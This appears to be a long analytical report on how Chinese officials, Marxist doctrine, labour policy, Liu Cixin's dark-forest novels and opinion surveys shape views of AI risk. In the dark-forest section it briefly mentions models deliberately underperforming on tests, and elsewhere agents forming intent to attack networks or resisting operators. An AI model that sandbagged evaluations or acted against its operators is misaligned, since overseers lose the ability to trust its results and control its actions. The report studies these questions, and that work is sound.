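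In July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference for the first time. He spoke mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries, and keeping it safe and secure. A leading AI safety researcher joked at the conference that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". In Washington that September, Xi said AI must stay under human control.

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for an AI slowdown as "fearmongering" and that state media called them a "Cold War playbook". Yet in mid-September the ministry's spokesman had answered questions about the American warnings by asking for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control".

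These statements are consistent if falling behind is also a danger. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" in the same sentence that brings up catastrophic risk. Under the holistic concept, slow AI progress would leave China less secure against American hackers, American sanctions and its own economic problems. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. If the country in the lead proposed an international slowdown, Beijing would see it as a way to keep that lead, whatever Amodei intended.

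The same concern affects what China shares. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions, many of them in AI, to the list of technologies that companies need permission to export or may not export at all, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Officials who see models as a strategic asset have a security reason to restrict them that is unrelated to what the models might do on their own.

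President Trump's visit to Beijing in May brought AI into the strategic dialogue between China and the United States, and in September the White House announced regular talks on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua, said in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作* ("Risk of AI losing control emerges") that people were still working out how serious an accident had to be before one country should tell another. Graylin and colleagues expect more progress on terrorists and criminals, whom both governments can blame, than on rogue models, which a Chinese or American company would have built.

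### Whose survival?

TC260 asks for prompt action against threats to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development, listed in that order. It doesn't suggest that human survival should outweigh the rest, whereas the concept of existential risk places threats to humanity as a whole far above smaller disasters.

The Chinese state's way of grading AI risks also gives more weight to visible risks than to catastrophic ones. A regulator is supposed to consider how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A chatbot with 200 million users could score highly on all three. An experimental model used by only 50 researchers in a lab to help design its successor might score highly on intelligence but low on breadth of use, although Western arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe are largely about systems like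 that.

Existential risk is the broader idea in one respect. Toby Ord counts a permanent, inescapable tyranny as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives it, because humanity would have lost its potential. AI could make such a regime possible by monitoring everyone and replacing the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse orders. The holistic concept has no obvious place for this danger, because it treats the Party's hold on power as the foundation of everyone else's security. Chinese officials can hardly warn that AI might keep the government in power forever, though they can warn that it might seize power itself.

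China and the West also differ in who decides what counts as an AI danger. In the West, private donors and researchers decided that AI might kill everyone, then spent years persuading companies and governments. In China, a scientist can warn of a danger and a company can help draft the framework, but officials decide which dangers to regulate. They also control much of the information. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that, under rules from 2025, companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai had posted on its website a list of software vulnerabilities found by one of its models, but later took it down and said that it would publish future findings through the state's databases.

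## What does Marxist and people-centred doctrine say about AI?

The officials who decide which AI dangers to regulate serve a party that still bases its programme on Marxism. Chinese universities require all their students, including those who go on to train language models, to take courses in it. Marx wrote at length about what machines do to a society, but the danger he saw was very different from the one Yudkowsky or Carlsmith sees.

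### Machines and their owners

Marx started from the productive forces, meaning the tools, materials, skills and knowledge that people use to make things, which tend to grow over time. The relations of production determine who owns the tools, who works for whom and who keeps the proceeds. Law, government and ideas form a "superstructure" on top of this economic base. When the productive forces outgrow the relations of production, those relations hold production back until people replace them. Marx's best-known example linked the hand mill to the feudal lord and the steam mill to the industrial capitalist.

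In Marxist theory, machines are instruments with no interests of their own. Marx blamed the misery of English weavers on the factory owners who used power looms to cut wages. He thought the workers who smashed machines had yet to learn that their real quarrel was with how the owners used the machines.

Suppose an insurance company replaces 500 call-centre staff with a language model. A Marxist would say that the company could have used the same model to give all 500 a shorter working week, and that they lost their jobs because the shareholders kept the savings. Better alignment wouldn't have helped them, since the model did what its owners wanted. But this argument doesn't address the risk that a model pursues a goal nobody intended, which a change of owner won't necessarily fix.

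China's leaders still use Marx's vocabulary. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 (in English, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*), they promise to "better adapt the relations of production to the productive forces". The promise comes in a passage about removing obstacles to growth, so they mean something much milder than revolution. Their plans for data, for example, include clearer property rights, a national system for registering those rights, and ways to share the revenue.

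### New quality productive forces

Xi Jinping introduced the term "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力) in 2023 to describe growth that comes from advanced technology rather than from adding workers and investment. In Marx's terms, better-skilled workers use better tools on new kinds of material. Yet Xi's main measure of success is total factor productivity, the economic growth left after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and capital. That measure comes from mainstream Western economics, so the concept is only partly Marxist.

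The government applied the term to AI in August 2025, in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually shortened to AI Plus. The plan promises "revolutionary leaps for productive forces" and profound changes in the relations of production. It targets a penetration rate for new smart devices and AI agents of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and projects that China will have entered a new stage of economic and social development by 2035. Despite its Marxist language, the plan doesn't seem intended to abolish capitalism, since it also encourages companies to attract AI talent with shares and stock options.

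The Five-Year Plan continues AI Plus to 2030, with uses ranging from electricity grids and crop breeding to tutoring. The draft listed 109 major projects, 28 of them meant to develop new quality productive forces. Xinhua's *China's five-year blueprint set to fast-track tech adoption on factory floor* (2026) describes the aim as moving technologies from laboratories into factories.

The Party believes that better machines drive history forward, so it has a reason to develop AI quickly, since slowing down would delay the social progress it expects. A Marxist who feared AI's effects would more naturally try to change who controls it than ask people to stop building it.

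### What "people-centred" means

Official English texts translate two Chinese expressions as "people-centred". The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (October 2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses 以人为本 (*yi ren wei ben*), which puts human beings first. AI Plus uses 以人民为中心 (*yi renmin wei zhongxin*), which puts "the people" at the centre. In Party usage, the people are a political body whose interests the Party represents. A foreign delegate can therefore agree that AI should serve human beings without agreeing that the Party decides what serves the people. The Five-Year Plan lists "putting people first" as a core principle, directly after the Party's overall leadership.

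In the 2023 initiative, the ministry asked developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, to ensure that it "always remains under human control", and to make systems that others could review, monitor and trace. The initiative doesn't explain how a developer would keep control of a system more capable than its operators, the problem that worries Western safety researchers most.

The ministry also wanted every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI. It objected to technological monopolies and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, an obvious reference to American export controls. This resembles Marx's complaint about factory owners, with countries in place of classes. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) again asked for AI to be controllable and fair. A year later, in AI Plus, the State Council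 called AI an international public good and promised to help poorer countries develop it.

People-centred AI also has to express the right values. The ministry told an international audience that humanity's common values are peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. Chatbots in China must uphold "core socialist values", which also include democracy and freedom, alongside patriotism and harmony. However, Human Rights in China (2026) calls the political and ideological controls on generative AI extensive.

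### Can AI create value?

Marx's economics raises the harder question of whether machines can create value at all. He argued that only human labour adds new value to a product, while a machine passes on its own cost bit by bit as it wears out. If a company spends 100 million yuan training a model that answers ten billion questions before it becomes obsolete, the model transfers 0.01 yuan of value to each answer. The engineers who built the model created that value.

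Marx's theory that only human labour creates new value can still explain the huge profits that AI can bring. Suppose translators normally need an hour for a page and charge 100 yuan. An agency whose staff only have to check a model's output for six minutes can still charge nearly 100 yuan and keep the difference. Once every agency has the model, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of six minutes' work and a little computing. The extra profit that made the model look like a source of value then disappears.

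A model that can do everything a translator does, and learn new jobs too, seems to deserve the same credit for creating value. A Marxist can answer that value is a relation between people who must exchange their work in order to live, and a model has no wage to bargain over and no rent to pay. This answer defends the theory but makes it less useful for a world with superintelligence. A fully automated economy could produce enormous quantities of goods and almost no new value in Marx's sense, and people's lives would depend on who owned the machines. Marx himself, in notebooks from 1857–58, expected labour time to stop being a sensible measure of wealth if machines did most of the work.

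At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, a DeepSeek spokesperson predicted that AI would eventually free people from work completely, which might sound good but would severely disrupt society. According to Stephen G., in *China on AI Job Loss*, the spokesperson asked AI companies to tell the public which jobs might disappear first. So at least one Chinese developer has publicly discussed what its technology could do to society, although the warning was about work rather than human survival.

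Cai Fang, perhaps China's best-known labour economist, expects AI to match or surpass human intelligence before long and to replace more and more human jobs. Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions*, reports that he wants China to increase social spending and seriously consider a universal basic income. He would also subsidise work that people value for its own sake, such as the performing arts and physical bookshops. His proposals concern how people would live if AI became that capable, whereas Western writers on superintelligence usually ask first whether people could control it.

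### Alienation and the human subject

Marx used "alienation" to describe how wage labour turns people's own work into something foreign that has power over them. AI provides some literal examples. A customer service worker who corrects a chatbot's mistakes all day may be training her replacement, and a courier may have to follow routes set by an algorithm trained on the routes of couriers like him. The Five-Year Plan addresses the courier's problem by calling for closer supervision of platforms' data and algorithms, and for platforms to set fairer labour rules.

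Marx also saw human beings as the subject of history. He thought that people change the world through labour and change themselves in the process. A superintelligence that set its own goals would be hard to fit into this picture, because it would not be a worker, an owner or a tool. AI Plus hints at the difficulty when it calls for a public security system covering "natural persons, digital humans, and intelligent robots".

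In AI Plus, the State Council asks academics to study how AI affects human judgement and ethics, and to develop a theory of "AI for good". Shi Ying's essay on the "intelligent society", discussed in Backer's *Reflections on 石英, “智能社会”研究三题* (2025), is part of a project to build an independent Chinese system of knowledge in philosophy and social science. Backer (2024) republished five Chinese academic essays on the Global AI Governance Initiative, including one on the initiative's significance for the world by Fei Yanying of Dalian University of Technology and Zhao Kai, a doctoral student at the university's School of Marxism. Scholars who take their subjects from government documents can still disagree, but they have less reason to start from a danger that the government hasn't named.

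### Two versions of humanity's future

Longtermists and Chinese officials both claim to be thinking about humanity's future. In 2023 China's foreign ministry said that the governance of AI "bears on the future of humanity", a sentence the longtermist philosopher Toby Ord could also have written.

Their views differ most on who should act. A longtermist donor or researcher can take responsibility for the future without permission, as Tallinn and Moskovitz did. AI Plus requires the Party's leadership throughout. An engineer who set out on her own to safeguard humanity would be taking on a job that the Party considers its own, even if she fully agreed with its policy.

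They also treat uncertainty differently. Longtermists rely on expected values, whereas the Five-Year Plan tells officials to "combat all the uncertainties with the certainty of high-quality development". It also calls for preparing for worst-case scenarios, but that doesn't require estimating how likely they are. Marx thought history had a direction, so his followers have usually asked how to help it along rather than how likely each outcome is. Still, the *Communist Manifesto* says that class struggle can end in the common ruin of both sides. A Marxist could accept that extinction would be the worst outcome, because it would rule out communism along with everything else, without calculating expected values.

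Chinese doctrine and Western safety research differ most over whether a machine can act for itself. AI Plus treats an "intelligent agent" (智能体) as a product and sets a target adoption rate for it in the same sentence as smart devices. In Western safety research, an agent is a system that pursues goals and might resist its operators. Afra Wang draws a related contrast in *Mandate of AI*, writing that Silicon Valley treats AI as the agent of its own future and the lab as the steward of that agency. TC260 has since moved towards the Western usage by warning that an agent may form an intention to attack a network, so Chinese officials can evidently describe a disobedient machine without first revising their theory of machines.

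### The test of jobs

Job losses from AI are a good test of how much the doctrine matters. Its goals include both rapid growth in the productive forces and protection for the people, and AI can make it hard to achieve both.

In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan recalls that in early 2024 about a dozen Chinese specialists who inform AI policy ranked seven risks for him by how much each worried them. The effect on jobs came sixth. In early 2026 it came second, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific, but he saw the same change in policy documents and state media.

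Several of his contacts traced the change to Wuhan, where Baidu was introducing driverless taxis. In June 2024 a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. About two weeks later a Baidu car hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument spread across Chinese social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by booking the cars and cancelling at the last minute, but he could find no record of it. Scanlon reports that the authorities then froze Baidu's approvals for new vehicles and its expansion into other cities for several months.

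Translators read a short passage on jobs in AI Plus differently. In CSET's translation, officials should use AI to assess risks to employment. In Sheehan and Scanlon's reading, officials should assess the risks AI poses to employment, which fits later policy better. A national standard soon gave companies optional guidance on making such assessments.

In a Beijing labour case, a technology company dismissed an employee after AI took over the work, arguing that circumstances had changed fundamentally since they signed the contract. The arbitrator disagreed, because such a change must be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control, and the company had chosen to adopt AI. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan, or about $114,000. Beijing's labour bureau published the decision as an example for similar cases. In a commentary that Sheehan translates, the state news agency Xinhua criticised such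 employers in terms close to Marx's, accusing them of "offloading the normal risks of technological iteration onto the worker".

National guidelines on AI and employment followed in October 2026. Under these, officials should be cautious about AI in labour-intensive industries and promote it first in dangerous jobs and where workers are scarce. Companies should consider an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected staff and help them retrain or find other work (Rai, 2026, *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*). The guidelines also call for changes in income distribution to let workers share the gains. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, told China Daily that the government had previously let technology advance and left the labour market to adjust, but now wanted to coordinate the two from the start.

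Scanlon argues that worker protection constrains policy. She cites the freeze in Wuhan and an industry representative who told her that the delivery company Meituan had limited its driverless vehicles under government pressure to protect millions of couriers. These decisions cost companies money and slowed a technology the government wanted to spread. But Scanlon attributes them to the Party's fear of protests and its need to keep living standards rising, and doesn't mention Marx. A government with no ideology might do the same with youth unemployment at 18%, the rate that 聯合新聞網's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業* gives for September 2026.

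The opposing view is that officials choose growth first and add the people-centred language afterwards. In March 2026 the analyst Shujing He said that spreading AI appeared to be a higher priority than preventing job losses. The Indian Express' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs, rejuvenate economy* quotes her adding that the optimistic language left officials room to respond later. The October guidelines don't entirely refute her view. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cina e IA*, they include no national limit on layoffs or general ban on automation. They encourage companies to help displaced workers but don't guarantee compensation, and it is unclear whether a bad risk assessment could stop a project.

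The timing also counts against the doctrine as an explanation. The Party was just as Marxist in early 2024, when Sheehan's specialists put jobs near the bottom of the list, as it was two years later. Sheehan attributes the specialists' earlier calm to experience: output per person had grown about 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and most people who lost one kind of work had found something better. The public mood changed over those two years, amid a weak job market and anger among some taxi drivers.

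Doctrine probably has more influence on which remedies officials consider, but they still choose the parts of it they like. Xi has warned against "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism" and criticised Latin American governments for supporting people who don't work, though a Marxist might expect a socialist state to tax the owners of AI and pay everyone else. Sheehan thinks Xi takes his philosophy and his idea of a disciplined ruling party from Marxism-Leninism, but not generous welfare. Cai Fang's basic income would pay people whether or not they worked, so Xi would have to give up one of his firmest economic opinions to accept it.

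## Does The Three-Body Problem shape Chinese thinking about AI?

Many Chinese students read Liu Cixin, who became famous for a trilogy he wrote while working as an engineer at a power plant. In *The Three-Body Problem*, *The Dark Forest* and *Death's End*, humanity learns that the Trisolarans, a much more advanced species, are coming to conquer the Earth, and spends the following centuries trying to survive. China Daily reports that the trilogy has appeared in 35 languages and sold more than four million copies outside China. Its vocabulary has entered Chinese business and politics, so it may also have influenced how people there think about AI.

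### From two axioms to the dark forest

In the second novel, a sociologist called Luo Ji works out how civilisations in space should treat one another. He starts from two axioms of what Liu calls cosmic sociology, that survival is a civilisation's primary need and that civilisations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays the same.

Because matter is limited, one civilisation's growth eventually leaves less for another, so any neighbour could become an enemy. A message to another star takes years, and a hostile civilisation would also claim to be friendly. Even two friendly civilisations can't be sure they are safe, because each has to wonder whether the other trusts it and whether the other feels trusted. Luo calls this the chain of suspicion.

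Waiting for better information is also dangerous. People went from Watt's steam engine to the atomic bomb in under two centuries, which is hardly any time in the life of a star. A primitive civilisation might therefore overtake a more advanced one before the two have exchanged many messages. Luo calls such a leap a technological explosion.

A mistake could mean extinction, and no amount of trade would make up for that. Luo concludes that a sensible civilisation hides and destroys any other civilisation it finds. He compares the universe to a dark forest full of armed hunters, all trying not to make a sound.

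Liu applies the same reasoning to people. When the Trisolarans destroy Earth's space fleet, five human ships escape with about 2,000 people on each. The commanders realise that attacking the other ships could improve their own chances of survival. None can be sure what the others intend, and they start shooting.

The two axioms alone don't imply this conclusion. *Dark Forest Theory*, an online essay with computer-checked proofs, points out that two civilisations could satisfy both axioms and still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions or rely on somebody to enforce a treaty. Luo's argument also depends on slow communication, unpredictable technology and an advantage for whoever strikes first.

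### A worked example

Suppose civilisation A has found civilisation B, but B hasn't found A. A can hide, make contact or strike. For A, destruction scores −100, peaceful trade scores 5 and being left alone scores 0. Launching a strike lowers A's score by 1. There is a 20% chance that B is hostile, meaning it would attack A if it knew where A was. Strikes succeed 90% of the time, and for now nobody can trace them.

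If A hides, B still has a 25% chance of finding it. A then dies only if B finds it, is hostile and strikes successfully, which has a probability of 4.5%, so hiding scores −4.5.

If A makes contact, B will certainly know where A is. The 18% chance of destruction subtracts 18 points from A's expected score, and the 80% chance of trade adds 4, for a total of −14. A strike subtracts 1 point, and if it fails, A is in the same position as if it had hidden. That risk subtracts about another half point, for a total of roughly −1.5.

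Striking is clearly best, even though B is probably friendly. With these payoffs, A should strike if the chance that B is hostile is above about 6.5%, and otherwise make contact.

The answer changes if a failed strike reveals who launched it, because any survivor would have a reason to strike back, however friendly it was before. The risk of a successful counterattack is 9%, so striking scores −10 and A should hide. A would still do better to strike if the chance that B was hostile were above 44%.

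If strikes can't be traced but effective defences mean that only 10% succeed, A has little to fear from B, and contact becomes the best choice.

| Assumption | Hide | Make contact | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes usually succeed and nobody can trace them | −4.5 | −14 | **−1.5** |
| A failed strike reveals the attacker | **−4.5** | −14 | −10 |
| Defences stop 90% of strikes | −0.5 | **+2** | −1.5 |

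Repeated contact can also keep the peace, provided the first strike isn't fatal. Suppose A and B trade every year, and each gains 5 a year from it. A surprise attack on a trusting partner gains the attacker 8 that year but starts a permanent war in which each side loses 10 a year. Compared with continuing to trade, the attacker gains 3 once and loses 15 in every later year, so attacking is worthwhile only if it values next year less than a sixth as much as this one.

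Distance makes this harder. If a message and its reply take 400 years, each round of the game lasts 400 years. A civilisation that discounts the future by 1% a year values the next round at about 2% of the present one, so it attacks. A civilisation with a discount rate of 0.1% values the next round at 67%, so it keeps the peace. Governments and AI companies on Earth can exchange messages in seconds, so this part of Luo's argument applies to them much less.

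### Fear of the other side's fear

So far only hostile civilisations have attacked anyone. The chain of suspicion starts to matter when A and B have found each other and both know it, because even a friendly civilisation may then attack out of fear.

In *Dark Forest Theory*'s model, each side can only wait or strike, and a failed strike reveals the attacker. With the numbers above, striking scores −10, while waiting scores −90 multiplied by the chance that the other side strikes. A should strike if it thinks that chance is above 11%.

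Suppose only 5% of civilisations are hostile. If A expects a friendly B to wait, waiting scores −4.5 and A waits too. If A expects B to strike even if B is friendly, waiting scores −90 and A strikes. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so two friendly civilisations may destroy each other although both would have preferred peace. If 20% are hostile, striking is the better choice even when every friendly civilisation waits.

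Thomas Schelling, the American economist and nuclear strategist, described this problem in 1960 as the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". He imagined a homeowner who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to.

*Dark Forest Theory* shows that suspicion can stop growing along Luo's chain before an attack becomes certain. If all civilisations have the same threshold for striking and the original threat is below it, none has a reason to strike first. Hiding is easier to justify than striking, because it makes sense whenever some civilisations are hostile, broadcasting makes discovery more likely and extinction is bad enough.

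A strike could also attract a civilisation the attacker hasn't noticed. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) considers a civilisation that knows its neighbour will keep attacking it. In a short game, striking is better than doing nothing if the chance that an unseen civilisation gets involved is at most 44.5%. Above that, the answer depends on what the unseen civilisation would do. In a game of two hundred rounds, the limit falls to about 4%. Exposure can occasionally help a civilisation, since a strong attacker may go elsewhere if it expects a weaker one to reach the target first.

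The risk of exposure makes it harder to explain who would do all the killing. Noahpinion's *The Dark Forest Hypothesis Is Absurd* argues that if fear makes everyone hide their strength, nobody is left to exterminate the others. According to Dam, *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, by the French economists Navarro and Pereau, treats the strike as a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants a threat removed but would prefer somebody else to take the risk.

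Liu's plot also depends on the danger of revealing a planet's location. Luo holds off the Trisolarans by threatening to broadcast theirs, which would reveal Earth's too. The peace lasts until humanity gives his job to Cheng Xin, an engineer. The Trisolarans expect that she won't carry out the threat, and they are right. So even in the novels, two civilisations that have found each other can avoid war for a while.

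### Who applies the dark forest to AI?

The clearest applications to AI are in English, and several are by Western writers. *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, a 2025 post on the American blog Continuations, uses the image for a world with several artificial superintelligences. It argues against an American "Manhattan project" to build one first, and suggests that having several would be safer because cooperative ones could help contain the others. It draws a parallel with nuclear deterrence. The worked example gives a reason for caution about that parallel, because deterrence requires the victim to survive and know whom to punish, and a superintelligence might be good at preventing both.

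*The Dark Forest of AI Cooperation*, an English-language newsletter post by axrlab, rewrites Luo's axioms as a "dark model theory" of rivalry between states. In this theory, security is a state's primary need, and states believe it depends on ever better AI, so they compete for the scarce inputs needed to build it. Each hesitates to share technology with a country that might not share back. Recursive self-improvement takes the place of the technological explosion. The writer doubts that it will happen, but argues that the theory works as long as enough people believe it might.

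That last point is persuasive, since governments act on what they expect. But countries can observe each other much more easily than civilizations in different star systems can. A government that shares safety research with a rival may find out within a year whether it gets anything in return, and can stop if it doesn't.

The dark forest also suggests that an intelligent agent would conceal its abilities. In *The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence*, the Polish theorist Bogna Konior proposes that human intelligence may lie in the gap between what we think and what we communicate. If that is right, a model that deliberately does badly on a test might be showing more intelligence than one that performs as well as it can. TC260 based its warning about such behaviour on reports of real models.

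Chinese readers have applied the trilogy to international politics on a much larger scale. The Communist Youth League's official account joined a discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu about why humanity had chosen Cheng Xin. Its answer compared Earth to China and Trisolaris to the United States, and received more than 80,000 votes, Zhang reports in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*. Other users compared Luo's deterrence to Mao's thinking about nuclear weapons. The argument that China needs to be strong against America can easily extend to AI, but these comments were about the wider rivalry.

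Some Western scholars read the novels for clues to Chinese strategy. Whitman Cobb's *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice* (2021), published in an American military journal, finds that the novels reveal ways of thinking systematically different from Western ones. Callahan's *China's Global Strategy as Science Fiction* (2023) argues that fiction has become the best guide because the authorities have restricted independent thought so severely.

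Zhang draws almost the opposite comparison from Whitman Cobb's. Luo's theory closely resembles neorealism, a mostly American school of international relations in which states can't be sure of one another's intentions and must put survival first. A Chinese official who reasons like Luo may have learned to from Schelling or the neorealist Kenneth Waltz. His reasoning alone doesn't show that he has read Liu or that this way of thinking is especially Chinese.

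### The Industrial Party

Liu's most political readers include the "Industrial Party" (工业党, *gongye dang*), an online movement whose members believe that China's survival depends on technological strength. It isn't an organised party. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Industrial Party* describes its commentators as typically young men with backgrounds in science or engineering, who join almost every public discussion of industrial policy or technological competition with America. They judge governments and societies by technological progress. The name comes from *A Study of the Industrial Party and the Sentimental Party*, an essay by the nationalist writer Wang Xiaodong, who sided with the engineers.

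Many of these readers hate Cheng Xin. She refuses to carry out Luo's threat because it would destroy both worlds, and the Trisolarans then occupy the Earth. Later she stops Thomas Wade, a ruthless former spy, from defying a ban on research into light-speed travel. Aliens then destroy the solar system, and almost nobody has a ship fast enough to escape. An Industrial Party reader can easily conclude from this that compassion and democracy get people killed, and that societies should never forbid a powerful technology.

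Liu doesn't endorse dictatorship in the novels, and Zhang thinks he would probably be disturbed by some of the far-right arguments built on them. But Liu has criticised Cheng Xin in similar terms, saying that she cared more about a clear conscience than about the consequences of her principles. In his view, truly selfless people would think of humanity as a whole. Many longtermists would agree that consequences for humanity matter enormously, but would usually add that breaking ordinary moral rules tends to end badly.

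The Center for Strategic Translation lists the rationalist movement among the closest American equivalents of the Industrial Party because both are loose online communities. Both also like long amateur fiction. Rationalists have Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, and the Industrial Party has *The Morning Star of Lingao*, in which modern Chinese people travel back to the Ming dynasty and industrialise it. When Afra Wang discussed the Industrial Party and its fiction on the Sinica Podcast, the host introduced the subject as a way for a country to explain why it fell behind.

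Yudkowsky fears that people will build a machine they can't control, while the Industrial Party fears that China will be too weak to resist somebody else's machines. An engineer who shares the Industrial Party's fear has a strong reason to work on AI and very little reason to slow down. The Industrial Party may therefore have competed with rationalism for the same kind of reader. Nobody has published figures on how many engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot or the other developers take part in the Industrial Party.

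### What Liu says about AI

Liu's comments on AI are much calmer than his novels. In late 2024 he said AI might greatly influence the productive forces, either by boosting them or in a more complicated way. "Productive forces" is a Marxist term, and most officials could have made the same comment.

Liu has said more about AI and writing. In China Daily's *Authors say AI has uncertain future in writing* (2025), he says he doesn't plan to use AI in his fiction for now, but thinks it may write well within five to ten years. When an interviewer asked him in March 2025 whether DeepSeek could replace science fiction writers, he suggested that AI might do so in 10 to 20 years, according to Global Times' *AI possibly replacing writers in 10-20 years* (2025). In these remarks he was discussing jobs and creative work, and he didn't present AI as one of the hunters in the dark forest of his novels.

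### Metaphors and decisions

Chinese technology companies find Liu's phrases useful. Afra Wang writes in *The China Tech Canon* that "dark forest law", "chain of suspicion" and "technological explosion" are common shorthand in boardrooms and policy circles. Another popular phrase is "dimensional reduction strike", named after the weapon that flattens the solar system into two dimensions. In business it can mean beating a rival by moving the competition to a level where the rival can't respond. People have also written about "Three-Body management science".

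Wang thinks such books "don't dictate policy or product" but influence how people imagine a hero or a collapsing society. That seems right, since a manager who warns of a dimensional reduction strike has usually already noticed a dangerous competitor. Zhang similarly thinks the trilogy has given nationalists vivid language for beliefs they already held.

Some Chinese institutions have taken Liu's work seriously. China's space agency once invited him to talk to engineers about using "sci-fi thinking" to find more imaginative solutions to scientific problems, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Liu Cixin’s War of the Worlds*. The invitation doesn't show that anyone there accepted his theory of civilisations. The Party journal *Qiushi* praised the trilogy as an example of how to tell Chinese stories to foreigners, according to European Review of Books' *The Chinese Communist Party embraces the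 sci-fi hit The Three Body Problem*.

Founders often name Western books as the ones that shaped them. Wang reports that Yang Zhilin of Moonshot credits *The Beginning of Infinity*, by the British physicist David Deutsch, with forming his thinking about language models. Deutsch argues that people can solve any problem with enough knowledge. Yang holds that fear must not halt progress, and Deutsch's argument fits that view much better than Luo's theory does.

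Inferring a Chinese lab's policy from its engineers' love of Liu is as risky as predicting Meta's safety policy from Mark Zuckerberg's reading list. The trilogy is popular in America too. Barack Obama recommended it, and Zuckerberg chose the first volume for his book club in 2015. Silicon Valley also often borrows from fiction, and Peter Thiel and others have named companies after things in Tolkien.

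No Chinese lab or regulator is known to have made a decision about AI because of the dark forest theory. A lab that followed it strictly would hide its best work, yet Chinese companies are the leading publishers of open-weight models. The export restrictions proposed in October 2026 fit the theory better, but the Chinese government could easily have got the idea from years of American chip controls instead.

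## Is Chinese optimism about AI cultural or political?

Liu's novels are full of dread, but in surveys most Chinese respondents say they like AI, while Americans are far less keen on it. This could help explain why visitors heard so little about catastrophe at the Chinese labs, since engineers see the same news as everyone else and hear similar views from their families. Commentators have traced the optimism to Chinese culture, to the Communist Party's control of public debate, and to four decades in which new technology and higher incomes arrived together.

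### What people tell pollsters

Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and 59% agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). *Boarding China's Last Bus* (Qian, 2026) puts the figure at over 85% in China and under 45% in the United States.

In early 2026, Ipsos found that 83% of respondents in China were excited by AI products, compared with 33% in the United States. CNN reported the figures, and a Slovenian news site repeated them in *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?* ("Why does AI dystopia worry China less than the US?").

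The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. According to DT Next's *Where are China's AI doomers?*, 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The Chinese figure may be lower than in the Ipsos survey partly because "risks" sounds worse than "drawbacks", the word Ipsos used.

The public relations firm Edelman (2025) polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries that October. It asked how much they trusted AI on a nine-point scale and counted the top four answers as trust. By that generous definition, 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI. When Edelman asked whether they embraced or rejected AI's growing use, only 54% embraced it, 10% rejected it, and more than a third did neither.

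| Survey | Answer | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2025 | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | over 85% | under 45% |
| Ipsos, 2026 | AI products are exciting | 83% | 33% |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | Benefits outweigh risks | 69% | 35% |
| Edelman, October 2025 | I trust AI | 87% | 32% |
| Edelman, October 2025 | I embrace its growing use | 54% | 17% |

Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people. In China this probably exaggerates the optimism, because poorer respondents are more worried. In an Edelman survey, 36% of the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents expected people like them to be left behind by generative AI, compared with 21% of the richest quarter. But among the richest quarter of Americans the figure was 47%, so surveying more Chinese farmers would be unlikely to close the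 gap between the two countries. The Melbourne researchers also found that differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education.

In 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries, not including mainland China, and found that a median of 34% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In 2026 Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, and more of them expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that respondents in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka trusted China more than the United States or the European Union to regulate AI responsibly. That is evidence about China's reputation abroad, and these respondents may trust Chinese regulation for reasons that people in China would not think of.

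### A culture that likes machines

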